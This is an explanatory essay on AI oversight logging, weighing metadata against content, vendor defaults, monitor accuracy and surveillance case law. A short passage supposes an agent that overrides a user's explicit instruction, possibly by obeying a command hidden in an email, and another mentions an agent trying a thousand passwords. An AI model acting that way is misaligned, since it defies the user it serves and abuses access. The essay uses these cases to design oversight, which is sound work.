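# How much content AI oversight logs need, and what it costs in privacy

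## What an AI system's log can record

A log is a record that software writes as it runs. Companies that run AI systems use logs for billing, repairs and oversight. For oversight, they search the logs for misuse, where a person uses an AI system to do harm, and for misaligned behaviour, where an AI system acts against the intentions or limits set by the people responsible for it.

The most basic logs contain only metadata, which is data about an exchange other than its words. Metadata includes the account, the time, the network address, the model, the names of any tools the model called and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Fuller logs also contain content, which is the words, files, tool inputs and tool outputs that pass between user, model and tools. A transcript is the full ordered record of a session's content.

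If an overseer can find harm from metadata alone, there is little reason to keep the text of everyone's letters and questions. Otherwise, someone has to decide how much text to keep and who may look at it. This question has to be answered for agents as well as chatbots. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps and acts by calling tools. A tool call is the model's request to run a command, open a page, send a message or use another program. An agent's log therefore contains actions as well as conversation.

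### One session in five layers

In an invented session, a woman asks an AI assistant with access to her email to find the referral letter from her doctor, book the earliest morning visit at the clinic, and keep the visit off her work calendar. The assistant makes four tool calls: it searches the mailbox, reads the letter, looks up free times in the clinic's system, and books one. The software sends the model her request and then the result of each call in turn, so the session takes five model requests.

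OpenTelemetry is an open project that publishes shared formats for software monitoring data. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* have a field for nearly everything in that session. Each field has a requirement level, and software that follows the conventions leaves "opt-in" fields empty until somebody turns them on.

| Layer | The booking session | Fields in the standard | On by default |
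|---|---|---|---|
| Request metadata | Five requests to one model within a minute; 31,000 tokens in, 1,900 out; no errors | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.conversation.id`, `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `error.type` | Yes |
| Tool names and outcomes | `search_mail`, `read_message`, `find_slots`, `book_slot`; all succeeded | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id`, `error.type` | Yes |
| Tool inputs and outputs | The search terms "oncology referral"; the letter; the free times; her name and phone number on the booking form | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | No |
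| Conversation text | Her request, including the line about the work calendar; the assistant's reply; the developer's standing instructions to the model | `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages`, `gen_ai.system_instructions` | No |
| Written reasoning | The model's working: the letter asks for a biopsy within two weeks, so Thursday is better than the Monday after next | A `reasoning` part inside the messages | No |

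Request metadata and tool names count as metadata, and everything below them in the table is content. Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a model produces while working towards an answer. OpenTelemetry has a separate message part for it. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the project's full list of fields, also has a separate field for the number of tokens used for reasoning, so a log can record the amount of reasoning without the text.

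The layers overlap more than the table suggests, because tool results go back to the model as part of the chat history and so also appear in the conversation field. In OpenTelemetry's example of a question about the weather in Paris, the messages field contains the tool call, the city and the answer "rainy, 57°F". A company that logs the woman's conversation in this format will also log her letter unless it filters the letter out. Logging the tool inputs without the conversation would be much easier than logging the conversation without the letter.

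None of the generative AI fields identifies the user, but products add identifying fields of their own. In Claude Code, a coding agent, Anthropic attaches the user's email address, account and organisation to each event when the user has signed in with a Claude account.

### What is off by default, and why

OpenTelemetry tells developers not to capture instructions, messages or outputs by default, because of storage costs, regulation, and the need for different access rules for operational data and user data. OpenTelemetry's older *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* allowed software to capture prompts as long as someone could turn this off, and privacy was first among the reasons for that option.

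A company that wants to keep the text can write it into the log entry itself, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for testing before launch. It can also put the text in separate storage and leave only a reference in the log. OpenTelemetry recommends this for live products with large volumes or sensitive data, because the company can then restrict access to the text without restricting access to the log. An engineer investigating a slow booking would see times, token counts and the reference, but would need separate permission to read the oncology letter.

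The standard leaves content recording off by default, but vendors' defaults vary, so a particular deployment may not follow it. According to Sentry's *Data Privacy*, the error-tracking company's product collects model names, token counts, tool names and execution times when a single setting is off, and full inputs and outputs when it is on. Sentry also scrubs card numbers and passwords from most of the data it receives, but by default not from the fields that hold AI prompts and tool outputs. Redpanda, whose platform runs agents for other companies, records everything unless the customer sets an agent to metadata only, according to its *How Observability Works*. Spencer Niemi, writing for the search company Elastic, notes that Anthropic's Claude Code redacts prompts and tool arguments by default, while its Cowork agent includes full details automatically.

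A log can still be incomplete with content turned on. With tool details enabled, Claude Code cuts each tool-input value at 512 characters and the whole input at about 4,000. A separate setting records tool output, but not for calls that fail or files that are images or PDFs. If the agent had read the doctor's letter as a PDF through Claude Code's file-reading tool, the tool-output record would lack the most important document in the session. Another setting writes whole requests and responses to files, but Claude Code removes the model's extended reasoning even from those. An overseer who finds no trace of an event in such a log should check whether the software would have recorded it before concluding that it didn't happen.

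### Metadata that carries meaning

An outsider can learn very little from the name `book_slot`. But developers choose tool names, and if the clinic had called its tool `book_oncology_visit`, the default log would contain the fact the woman most wanted to keep from her employer. Anthropic's Claude Code replaces the names of tools from user-added servers with the placeholder `mcp_tool`, unless an administrator turns on tool details. This protects the user, but it also means the overseer can't tell a calendar tool from a banking tool by name.

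Addresses are a harder case because they can reveal what a file contains. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect models to outside tools and files. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* includes a field for the address of whatever the agent reads, and one example value is `file:///home/user/documents/report.pdf`. If the file were named `oncology-referral.pdf`, the address would reveal most of what matters in the letter. OpenTelemetry puts a sensitivity warning on tool arguments but not on this field. Sentry marks the same kind of address as possible personal data because it can contain the user's file paths.

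Web addresses and search terms raise the same problem. Redpanda lists full web addresses among the fields of its HTTP layer, next to status codes and response sizes, and a clinic's booking address may well include the department and the date. Search text is treated more cautiously in OpenTelemetry, where recording the query an agent sends to a document store is opt-in and carries a warning. In Claude Code, the same setting controls whether logs include file paths, web addresses, search patterns and the commands an agent runs. A promise to keep "only metadata" therefore means little without a list of the fields. The law has its own, separate tests for what counts as content.

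A third kind of entry is the derived record, which software computes from content and keeps in its place, such as a risk score, category, summary or count. By default, Claude Code would log the length of the woman's request in characters instead of its text. When a model refuses a request, the default log shows whether the refusal came with one of a few set categories, but it includes the category itself, such as `cyber` or `bio`, only if an administrator has turned on tool details. OpenTelemetry has fields for an evaluator's score, a label for the score and a free-form explanation of it. Derived records differ greatly in how much they expose. A character count reveals almost nothing about the woman's health, while an explanation such as "correctly identified the cancer referral" would reveal her cancer referral to anyone who read the log.

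Even a hash can reveal the text it was made from. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that can't be reversed, but anyone can hash a guess and check whether it matches. Anthropic withholds the hash of a company's Claude Code settings unless an administrator asks for it, because an outsider could recover a short policy by trying likely ones. Someone could identify "oncology referral" from its hash in the same way, probably faster.

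### Five acts that people call logging

People who argue about logging often conflate five things that a company can do separately. Capturing means copying the text as it passes. Machine reading means running a program over the copy. Storing, usually called retention, means keeping the copy after the answer has been sent. Human reading means that a person opens the copy. Disclosing means that the company gives it to someone outside, such as a court or the police.

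A system can do only the first two. Suppose the company behind the assistant runs a monitor, a program (often another AI model) that reads records of use and flags suspected harm. The monitor could read the letter in memory, record "no concern" and discard the text. The logging standard, OpenTelemetry, allows this. It describes an optional hook that lets a developer's own code receive the messages before the software writes them anywhere. The hook works whether or not content logging is on, and it can change what the log will contain. A developer could put a monitor there and store only its verdict.

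Zero data retention is a contract term under which a provider keeps no prompts or outputs after answering, with stated exceptions. The term does not by itself bar automated systems from reading the text while the request is in progress.

A system can also, in principle, store transcripts while limiting which people can read them. Redpanda requires a specific permission to view transcripts, and among its built-in roles only administrators have it. But its ready-made policy templates grant the same permission at every level from "read only" upwards, so how many people can actually read transcripts depends on how each customer sets up its accounts.

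### Who keeps the log

Up to four parties may hold part of the booking session. The model provider receives the text of each request because the model needs it to answer. A cloud host may sell access to the model and handle the traffic instead of the provider. The company that deploys the assistant can collect its own log, and the user's device may hold another copy. Claude Code, for example, keeps session transcripts on the developer's machine for 30 days by default.

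These copies differ. Claude Code's exported events go only to the collector the deploying company has chosen, and Anthropic gathers its own operational data separately. When a company reaches the model through Amazon Bedrock or another cloud host, the exported events identify an installation and a session but not a person, unless the company attaches a name. A provider can compare accounts across many customers, while an employer sees only its own staff but knows who they are and what their jobs require.

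Misuse and misaligned behaviour may call for different layers of these logs. If the woman's former partner gets into her account and uses the agent to go through her mail, each tool call is one that she might have made herself, and the letter is the same. The best clue is in the request metadata, such as an unfamiliar network address or an odd hour. If the woman herself is at the keyboard and the agent puts the visit on her work calendar after all, the request metadata looks normal. The tool names show a new calendar entry and the tool inputs show which calendar, but the overseer needs her original request to know that she had ruled that calendar out. The overseer would also want the agent's written reasoning, to learn whether it lost track of the instruction, followed a command hidden in an email, or deliberately overrode her.

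The split is only approximate. A request for help with malware is misuse that shows in the conversation text. An agent that tries a thousand passwords may be detectable from tool names and failed outcomes alone.

A log does not always show who asked for an action or whether a person chose it. When a developer starts a session, Anthropic logs the agent's commands and file edits under the developer's identity. A separate field records how the agent got permission for each call: the user approved it once, the user approved it permanently, a company script allowed it, or a setting let it through with no prompt. This helps separate what the person chose from what the agent did. However, the value for settings covers everything from company policy to an earlier approval in the same session, and the event does not show which applied. When staff call on Claude in a shared channel, it works under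 the organisation's identity, and the user fields no longer identify who asked. Redpanda keeps a separate audit log for attribution, which records the accountable user, the agent that acted for that user where known, and whether the system allowed the action.

### Measuring a monitor

A person or program has to review a log to detect anything in it. Claude Code emits only raw events, and Anthropic leaves anomaly detection and alerts to the security software of the company using it. Recall and the false-positive rate describe how well a monitor does this job. Recall is the share of harmful cases it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags.

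A monitor's recall and false-positive rate both matter because harm is rare. Suppose that 100 sessions in a million are harmful, and that a monitor has a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. It flags 90 harmful sessions and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged sessions is harmful. If people review the flags by opening transcripts, almost everyone whose words they read has done nothing wrong. An extra layer of content can improve this by raising recall, or by letting the monitor dismiss more harmless sessions before a person opens them. Whether the improvement justifies keeping the text depends on how large the improvement is for the harm in question.

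## Content and metadata in surveillance law

Courts had to decide how to treat private communications, and records about them, long before AI logs existed. In the United States, they started with mail. In *Ex parte Jackson* (1878), the Supreme Court held that officials need a warrant to open a sealed letter but not to look at the outside. Postal workers have to read the address to deliver a letter, but they don't need to read what's inside.

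The Court took longer to protect telephone calls. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), it let police tap phone lines without a warrant because they had not entered anyone's property. It reversed that position in *Katz v. United States* (1967), after FBI agents had recorded a man's calls from a public phone booth. Under the test that grew out of *Katz*, the government conducts a search when it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. The Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, then usually requires a warrant. To get one, police must show a judge probable cause, meaning a fair probability that they will find evidence of a crime.

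The Court has treated dialled numbers differently from the content of calls. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), police had asked a phone company to record the numbers that a robbery suspect called from home. The Court held that this was not a search, because the caller had voluntarily given the numbers to the company. It had reasoned the same way about a bank customer's cheques and deposit slips in *United States v. Miller* (1976). Under this third-party doctrine, a person who gives information to a company takes the risk that the company will pass it to the government.

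Whether information is protected depends on what it is under the sealed-envelope rule, and on who received it under the third-party doctrine. The two rules lead to the same result for letters and phone calls, since the carrier receives only the address. But the third-party doctrine can also remove protection from content, such as a cheque's record of who paid whom, how much, and often what for. The rules conflict for AI chats, because the company that carries the words also receives them.

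### The tiers in the 1986 statutes

Congress set separate tiers for content and records in the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. The Act, as amended, still determines what American investigators need to obtain each. The last column below shows the nearest match in the booking session, assuming the Act covers AI providers, which is disputed.

| What investigators want | What they need | Nearest match in the booking session |
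|---|---|---|
| Content as it passes | A wiretap order: probable cause of a listed crime, and a showing that ordinary methods have failed or probably would | Her request as she types it |
| Stored content up to 180 days old | A warrant | Last week's transcript |
| Older stored content | By the text of the Act, a subpoena or court order with notice to the user; in practice, a warrant | Last year's transcript |
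| Other records about a customer | A court order, based on specific facts suggesting that the records matter to an investigation | Tool names and token counts |
| Name, payment details, session times and network address | A subpoena | Her account and login times |
| Addressing data as it passes | A court order, which follows almost automatically once a government lawyer certifies relevance | Network addresses as she connects |

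The 180-day limit made some sense in 1986, when people downloaded their email and a message left on a server for six months looked abandoned. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution requires a warrant for email of any age. Large providers have insisted on a warrant ever since.

The Act defines contents as any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. This definition covers more than the words themselves, and judges have found it especially hard to apply to web addresses. In *In re Zynga Privacy Litigation* (2014), one appeals court held that the address of the page a user had been viewing was not content. In *In re Google Cookie Placement* (2015), another held that a web address can be content if it shows what the person was reading.

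AI logs contain many such borderline fields. The tool name `book_slot` looks like a record, and the search text "oncology referral" looks like content. A derived record such as the category `bio` is harder to classify. A company might call it metadata because it contains none of the user's words, but it is information about the meaning of what the user wrote, so a court could well treat it as content.

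### The NSA's telephone records

*Smith* concerned one suspect's phone, but the US government later relied on it to justify collecting call records in bulk. Under a program that the *Guardian* revealed in June 2013, the National Security Agency (NSA) obtained daily records from phone companies showing which number had called which, when, and for how long. It did not collect the conversations themselves, and it kept the records for five years. An analyst with reasonable suspicion that a number was connected to terrorism could look up its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each number had contacted 100 others, these three steps would reach about a million numbers.

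Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, explained in a declaration for a lawsuit against the program why collecting call records threatens privacy even when the calls themselves are not recorded. Call records have a fixed format, so a computer can easily sort, link and count them. Recorded speech is harder to analyse because it needs transcribing and often translating, and it contains slang and ambiguity. Some single calls reveal their subject, such as a call to a suicide hotline, while others do so only in sequence. In one of Felten's examples, a young woman calls her gynaecologist, then her mother, then a man she has often phoned late at night, and then a family planning centre that offers abortions.

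In December 2013, two federal judges reached opposite conclusions about whether the program was constitutional. In *Klayman v. Obama*, on 16 December, Judge Richard Leon found it probably unconstitutional, because the Court in *Smith* could not have imagined collection on this scale. In *ACLU v. Clapper*, on 27 December, Judge William Pauley upheld it because *Smith* was still binding and, in his view, collecting a huge number of unprotected records did not make any of them protected. An appeals court reversed Pauley in 2015 on the ground that Congress had never authorised the program, so it didn't settle the constitutional question.

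In January 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Over seven years, the program helped identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him without the program. Two of the board's five members opposed ending the program, partly because call records can also reassure investigators that a foreign plot has no domestic link.

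Congress ended the bulk collection in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. The phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court's approval to request those connected to a particular number. This was little more useful than the bulk collection. The board reported in 2020 that the new program had cost about $100 million over four years and had only twice given the FBI information it didn't already have.

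This is strong evidence against keeping everyone's metadata in the hope of spotting a rare plot. It is much weaker evidence against using metadata in ordinary investigations, where police start from a known crime and look for the culprit. Phone records have been very useful in those investigations, which is why the third-party doctrine came back to the Supreme Court.

### Carpenter and Chatrie

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) is the leading American ruling on metadata, and it builds on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). In *Carpenter*, police investigating a string of shop robberies had obtained seven days of a suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The records came from phone masts and contained no call or message content. The Court held that obtaining them was a search. It declined to apply the third-party doctrine because a record of someone's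 movements reveals far more than dialled numbers do, and because people do not really choose to share a record that their phone creates automatically.

*Carpenter* left open whether police could freely obtain data covering a shorter period. In *Chatrie*, they obtained two hours of data. A man had robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000 in May 2019, and he had appeared to be talking on a phone as he approached. Police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to find the phones that were near a place at a given time. They served it on Google, whose optional Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres.

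Google first handed over anonymised data on 19 devices that had been within 150 metres of the building during the hour around the robbery. Police picked nine, and Google gave police two hours of movements for each, including movements outside that radius. Police then picked three and received the names linked to them, including Okello Chatrie's.

On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held, six to three, that this was a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the six, rejected an exception for short requests. The recordings in *Katz* had lasted only 18 minutes, and police who can choose any two hours from a complete archive have the power of the whole archive. She also rejected the argument that Chatrie had given up his privacy by turning the service on. Almost everything people do on a phone requires them to turn something on, and Google had repeatedly prompted users to enable the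 service, sometimes warning that the phone would not work correctly without it. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have treated the location history as Chatrie's property.

The Court did not decide whether the search was lawful. It left the appeals court to determine whether the warrant had probable cause at each of the three steps and described the search narrowly enough. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought at least the last two steps failed. The warrant set no criteria for narrowing the list, and the officers first asked for more data on all 19 devices, reducing their request to nine only because Google insisted. The Court also did not rule on the good-faith exception, which lets courts admit evidence that police obtained in reasonable reliance on a faulty warrant. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that the exception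 will apply, which would allow the evidence to be used against Chatrie even if the warrant was faulty.

Justice Samuel Alito, in the main dissent, considered this an ordinary third-party case. He argued that Chatrie had agreed to let Google use his location for its own business, that most account holders never turned the service on, and that two hours of location data around a public building is not a chronicle of anyone's life. He also asked how location data differs from bank records, which police can still get without a warrant even though they can show visits to a psychiatrist or gifts to a church. His complaint is fair, because Kagan tells lower courts which features made location data special but not how much of each feature another kind of record would need to get the same protection.

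Still, the Court has now given location records much the same constitutional protection as a sealed letter. An American court can no longer reject a privacy claim just because the record contains no words. It has to consider how revealing the record is and whether the person really shared it.

The ruling leaves *Smith* and *Miller* in force for the records they covered. Police may also be able to buy data that they would need a warrant to demand. Don Bell of the Project on Government Oversight wants Congress to close that gap, according to CyberScoop's *Supreme Court delivers ‘major win’ for tech privacy in Chatrie ruling* (2026). In July 2025 Google moved Location History onto users' devices, so it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. This change may do more than the ruling to protect people whose phones are near a robbery.

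### Europe: retention first, access second

European courts have dealt mostly with retention, because EU law once made companies keep everyone's metadata. A 2006 directive required phone and internet providers to store traffic and location data, but not content, for six months to two years. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck the directive down, finding that such data, taken together, can allow very precise conclusions about people's habits, movements and relationships.

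In the same judgment, the court held that the directive had not affected the "essence" of the right to privacy, because nobody was keeping the content of communications. In *Schrems* (2015), it held that a law giving authorities general access to content does violate that essence. This distinction matters because a government can try to justify keeping metadata by pointing to a serious enough threat and good enough safeguards, but no safeguard can justify a measure that violates the essence of a right.

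In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), the court went further, describing a profile built from metadata as "no less sensitive" than content. It ruled that states may not require general retention of traffic and location data to fight crime, though they may require retention targeted at particular groups or places to fight serious crime. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it added exceptions that let a state order general retention for a limited time when it faces a genuine and serious threat to national security, and require providers to keep everyone's IP addresses to fight serious crime.

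A second *La Quadrature du Net* ruling, in April 2024, relaxed the rule on IP addresses. The case concerned a French agency that collected the addresses of people sharing copyrighted files and asked internet providers for their names. The court allowed general retention of IP addresses even for ordinary offences, as long as the provider keeps them strictly separate from other data, so that nobody can combine them into a picture of someone's private life. It accepted that an IP address may be the only lead to a person who commits an offence online. It required independent approval before the agency could link names to files when the link might reveal something intimate.

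The same reasoning would favour an AI provider that stores network addresses separately from conversation topics over one that logs both in the same row. Each field would be just as sensitive, but an employee or official with access to only one store could not link the two.

*Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021) concerned British agencies that intercepted internet traffic in bulk. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, was not persuaded that collecting metadata in bulk is necessarily less intrusive than collecting content. Content may be encrypted or reveal nothing of note, while metadata can show who people are, where they are and whom they contact. The court still let states apply somewhat different rules to the two.

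*Big Brother Watch* also breaks surveillance into stages. The judges thought the intrusion grows as an agency collects traffic, filters it by machine, has an analyst examine it, and then keeps and uses the results. A European court would probably count capturing an AI transcript and having a machine read it as an interference with privacy, though a smaller one than having a person read it.

Two February 2024 rulings by the European Court of Human Rights are consistent with the EU cases. In *Škoberne v. Slovenia*, the court found that keeping everyone's telephone metadata for 14 months violated the right to privacy. In *Podchasov v. Russia*, it ruled against a law that required messaging services to store all users' metadata for a year and the content of their messages for six months. *Podchasov* is the nearest European precedent for a law requiring AI companies to keep every transcript, but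 an imperfect one, because Russian security services could also access the stored messages directly, with few safeguards against abuse.

Governments still want general retention. In 2025 the European Commission consulted the public on new EU-wide rules to replace the 2006 directive. The court's decisions allow some general retention of IP addresses and subscriber identities, but much less of records of who contacted whom.

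### When machines can read the text

Felten argued against bulk metadata collection on two grounds. The first was that metadata reveals intimate facts, which the courts now largely accept. The second was that computers could process metadata easily but content only with difficulty, which was true in 2013 but no longer is. A language model can read a million conversations and produce a row for each, with separate columns for topic, mood, illness and politics, which makes content as easy to sort and link as phone records.

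No government could employ enough clerks to read everyone's mail, and this protected people even without help from the law. That protection is gone, so the case for guarding content is stronger than it was when courts first distinguished it from metadata. There is still at least as strong a case for guarding metadata, because the record of a call to an abortion clinic is as revealing as before.

Content is still the richer record. From the metadata of the booking session, an outsider could guess that the woman was seeing a doctor, but from the letter they could learn what the doctor suspects. Officials can also search content for opinions, which they can't do with a list of times and token counts. But people lie, joke and write fiction in text, and they find it harder to fake a pattern of logins over several months. An investigator will prefer the text for learning what someone thinks, but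 may well prefer the metadata for working out which accounts belong to the same person.

The argument that investigators need *some* record is the strongest, because it does not depend on how much effort reading takes. Police rarely begin with probable cause. They build it from smaller facts, such as who owns an account or when it was active, and many investigations would never start if each of those facts required a warrant. This justifies giving police limited records about a particular suspect, but not keeping everything about everyone. The history of the NSA's program suggests that the two differ greatly in how much they help investigations.

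*Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) gives only weak support to the argument that a program's reading harms nobody if people see only the alarms. In that case, the Supreme Court held that a drug dog's sniff of a car during a lawful traffic stop was not a search, because it could reveal only the presence of something illegal. An AI monitor can describe lawful text as easily as unlawful text, and most of its alarms may be false, as in the earlier example, where fewer than one flagged session in a hundred was harmful. Kagan's opinion in *Chatrie* does not help the argument either, since under it a search that turns up little is still a search.

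### Is a prompt a letter or a business record?

A letter's carrier sees the envelope, while its recipient sees the words and may show them to the police. An AI provider is both carrier and recipient, so whether the government needs a warrant for chats depends on which role the courts think matters.

There is a good argument that a chat is the user's own private paper, since people store chats in their accounts, return to them and delete them. In *Chatrie*, the U.S. Supreme Court compared Location History to emails, documents and photographs, which a user reasonably regards as his own even when they sit on a company's servers. WilmerHale, a law firm that filed a brief in the case, predicts in *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* that courts will extend protection more readily the more a user treats material as his own and the more it reveals about his activities. Both apply strongly to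 chats, but the holding in *Chatrie* covers only location.

Courts will most likely require a warrant for the text of chats. Kagan reasoned that people had not really shared their location data, because they did not want an outsider to look at it or use it. The counterargument is that chatbot users address their prompts to the company's product and seem to want it to look at them and use them. But people who turned on Location History also wanted Google to use their data, for example to recommend places and warn them about traffic on the way to work. If that did not count as sharing, asking a model to summarise a doctor's letter probably doesn't either. The outcome is much less certain for login times and token counts, which are closer to the dialled numbers in *Smith*.

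The 1986 Act may not cover AI chats. If it does, this constitutional question is less urgent, because the Act requires a warrant for recent stored content and restricts what providers may disclose voluntarily. Congress wrote it for services that carry messages between people and for services that store or process data for customers. For the second group, the Act protects content only if the provider has no authority to use it for anything beyond storage and processing. It may therefore not protect chats if an AI company's terms let it train models on them or review them for misuse.

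A case about a mass shooting has already raised the problem. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned an account linked to the attacker the previous June, but a second account stayed active. Victims, families and the provincial government sued the company in California. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that in December a judge there ordered the attacker's chats made public. OpenAI had cited the 1986 Act's rules on stored communications. *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*, by the lawyer Lee (2026), reports that the judge said OpenAI had not shown the law "applies to ChatGPT" and allowed only narrow redactions, such as instructions for making weapons.

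The court ruled only that one company had failed to prove its point in a dispute over sealing, so another court could still find that the Act covers chatbots. If courts settle on the view that it doesn't, users will lose both the statutory warrant requirement and the limits on voluntary disclosure. They would then have to rely on the Constitution for protection from the government and on the provider's promises for protection from everyone else.

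### What warrants for chats have sought

Investigators used the first publicly known warrant for ChatGPT user data to try to identify the person behind prompts they already had. Thomas Brewster reported in *Forbes* in October 2025 that the suspected administrator of a child-abuse site had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some harmless prompts, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a *Star Trek* character. The warrant to OpenAI covered the names, addresses and payment details on the account, and also the user's other conversations.

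Such a request works only if the provider has kept enough text to match the prompt to an account. It resembles a warrant to identify everyone who searched Google for a particular phrase, a practice that NC Criminal Law lists among those *Chatrie* has put in doubt. A warrant for one known user's chats is a conventional search, but a warrant to identify anyone who asked a chatbot about a certain poison would require the provider to search everybody's chats. Along with any poisoner, it would identify people who asked for innocent reasons, such as novelists and worried parents.

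Police can also obtain records of AI conversations without going through the provider. When FBI agents arrested the executive Bradley Heppner on fraud charges in November 2025, they searched his home under a warrant and seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A short retention period on the provider's servers would not have kept those documents from the agents.

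### Privilege for AI chats

After learning that he was the target of an investigation, Heppner used Claude to work out possible defences and later gave the results to his lawyers. He argued that these documents were privileged. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) rejected the claim. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and Claude is not a lawyer. Rakoff also found that the chats were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company collect inputs and outputs, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. The work-product doctrine, a separate rule that protects material prepared for litigation, did not apply either, because no lawyer had asked Heppner to prepare anything.

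Rakoff also considered the argument that entering a prompt is using software, like typing into an online word processor, rather than communicating. He thought this weakened the privilege claim further, since privilege depends on a trusting relationship between people.

On the day Rakoff announced his decision, a federal court in Michigan ruled in *Warner v. Gilbarco* to protect the AI materials of a woman representing herself in a civil case. The two decisions conflict less than Kirkland & Ellis (2026) suggest by presenting them as opposites. The Michigan plaintiff had no lawyer, so she was preparing the case herself. Work-product protection is also harder to lose than attorney-client privilege, because showing notes to an outsider forfeits work-product protection only if the notes are likely to reach the opponent. The court reasoned that AI platforms are "tools, not persons", as quoted in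 Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*, so using one was not disclosure to an adversary. According to Gil (2026), in *התייעצתם עם AI לפני שפניתם לעו"ד. תצטרכו לחשוף את השיחה?*, a Texas court later found that privilege covered a consultation with ChatGPT in a commercial dispute.

Rakoff's reliance on the privacy policy matters for the design of logs because he inferred a lack of confidentiality from what Anthropic was entitled to do with the chats. Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* points out that he did not address whether Heppner had opted out of training, or whether any human at Anthropic would ever have read the material. A provider that reserves broad rights to inspect chats for safety may therefore weaken its users' legal position even if it rarely uses those rights. *Chatrie*, decided four months later, makes that inference harder to defend when the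 question is whether police have conducted a search, since Google's terms had also mentioned disclosure to law enforcement. It does not change privilege law, which requires the person claiming protection to show that the exchange was confidential.

### A provider reading its own logs

None of these constitutional limits stops an AI company from reading its own logs. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, and it covers a private party's search only if the party acts as the government's instrument, a rule Gorsuch restated in *Chatrie*. The 1986 Act also exempts a provider's own access to messages stored on its service. A company can therefore run a monitor over every chat without a warrant, subject to its contracts, consumer-protection law and, in Europe, data-protection rules that bind private companies as well as states.

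The Constitution becomes relevant again when a company passes user content to the authorities. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched the hashes of four email attachments to those of known images of child abuse, and the company reported the files without any employee opening them. A police officer then opened them without a warrant. The appeals court held that this search was unlawful because the officer saw more than anyone at Google had seen. Other appeals courts have disagreed in similar cases. The case for requiring a warrant would be stronger for a chat flagged by an AI monitor, since a hash match identifies a file that someone has already examined, while a monitor's flag is only a judgement about new text.

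Mandatory monitoring would be riskier still. American law requires providers to report child-abuse images they find but expressly does not require them to search for such images, and courts have relied on this when treating the scanning as a private search. If Congress ordered AI companies to scan every transcript for misuse, defendants could argue that the companies were searching on the government's behalf without a warrant. Evidence that companies may freely collect today could then become inadmissible because the law required its collection.

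## What metadata reveals about people

Felten's warning about call records relied largely on hypothetical examples. Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell, computer scientists at Stanford, tested it on real phones and published the results in 2016 as *Evaluating the Privacy Properties of Telephone Metadata*. Lawyers had already cited early versions in litigation.

People may use metadata to try to identify someone, infer a trait such as an illness, or recover what they wrote or said. Phone records are good for identifying people and fairly good for inferring traits, but they contain no trace of what was said. Chatbot traffic does contain traces of the text, even when encrypted, because many chatbots send their answers a few letters at a time.

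### Phone records from 800 volunteers

More than 800 volunteers installed an Android app that copied the call and text history on their phones. The app collected phone numbers, times and lengths, but not the content of calls or texts. It also collected details from the volunteers' Facebook accounts, which the researchers used to check their guesses. The data covered more than 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts, according to Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016).

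The researchers tried to identify who the phone numbers belonged to, because defenders of bulk collection had argued that call records contain no names. They looked numbers up on Yelp, Google Places and Facebook, then searched by hand on Google and in Intelius, a commercial people-search database. They matched 82 per cent to a person or business, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Metadata* (2016). Most of those matches probably came from the manual searches and the paid database. In the team's early trial, described in *MetaPhone* (2013), automatic searches of the three free sites matched only 27 per cent of 5,000 numbers. For a random 100 numbers, under an hour of Google searches matched 60, and Intelius alone matched 74. An agency with access to a good database would therefore need few people to search by hand.

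To guess where a volunteer lived, the researchers located the businesses the volunteer had phoned, found the largest cluster of calls and took its median position. The result matched the city on the volunteer's Facebook profile 57 per cent of the time. Identifying a volunteer's partner was often easier. An early analysis in *MetaPhone* (Mutchler, 2013) found that over 60 per cent of volunteers in a relationship called their partner more than anyone else, and over 70 per cent texted their partner most. Determining whether a volunteer had a partner at all was harder. A classifier that recognised more than eight in ten people in a relationship also misclassified one in three single people.

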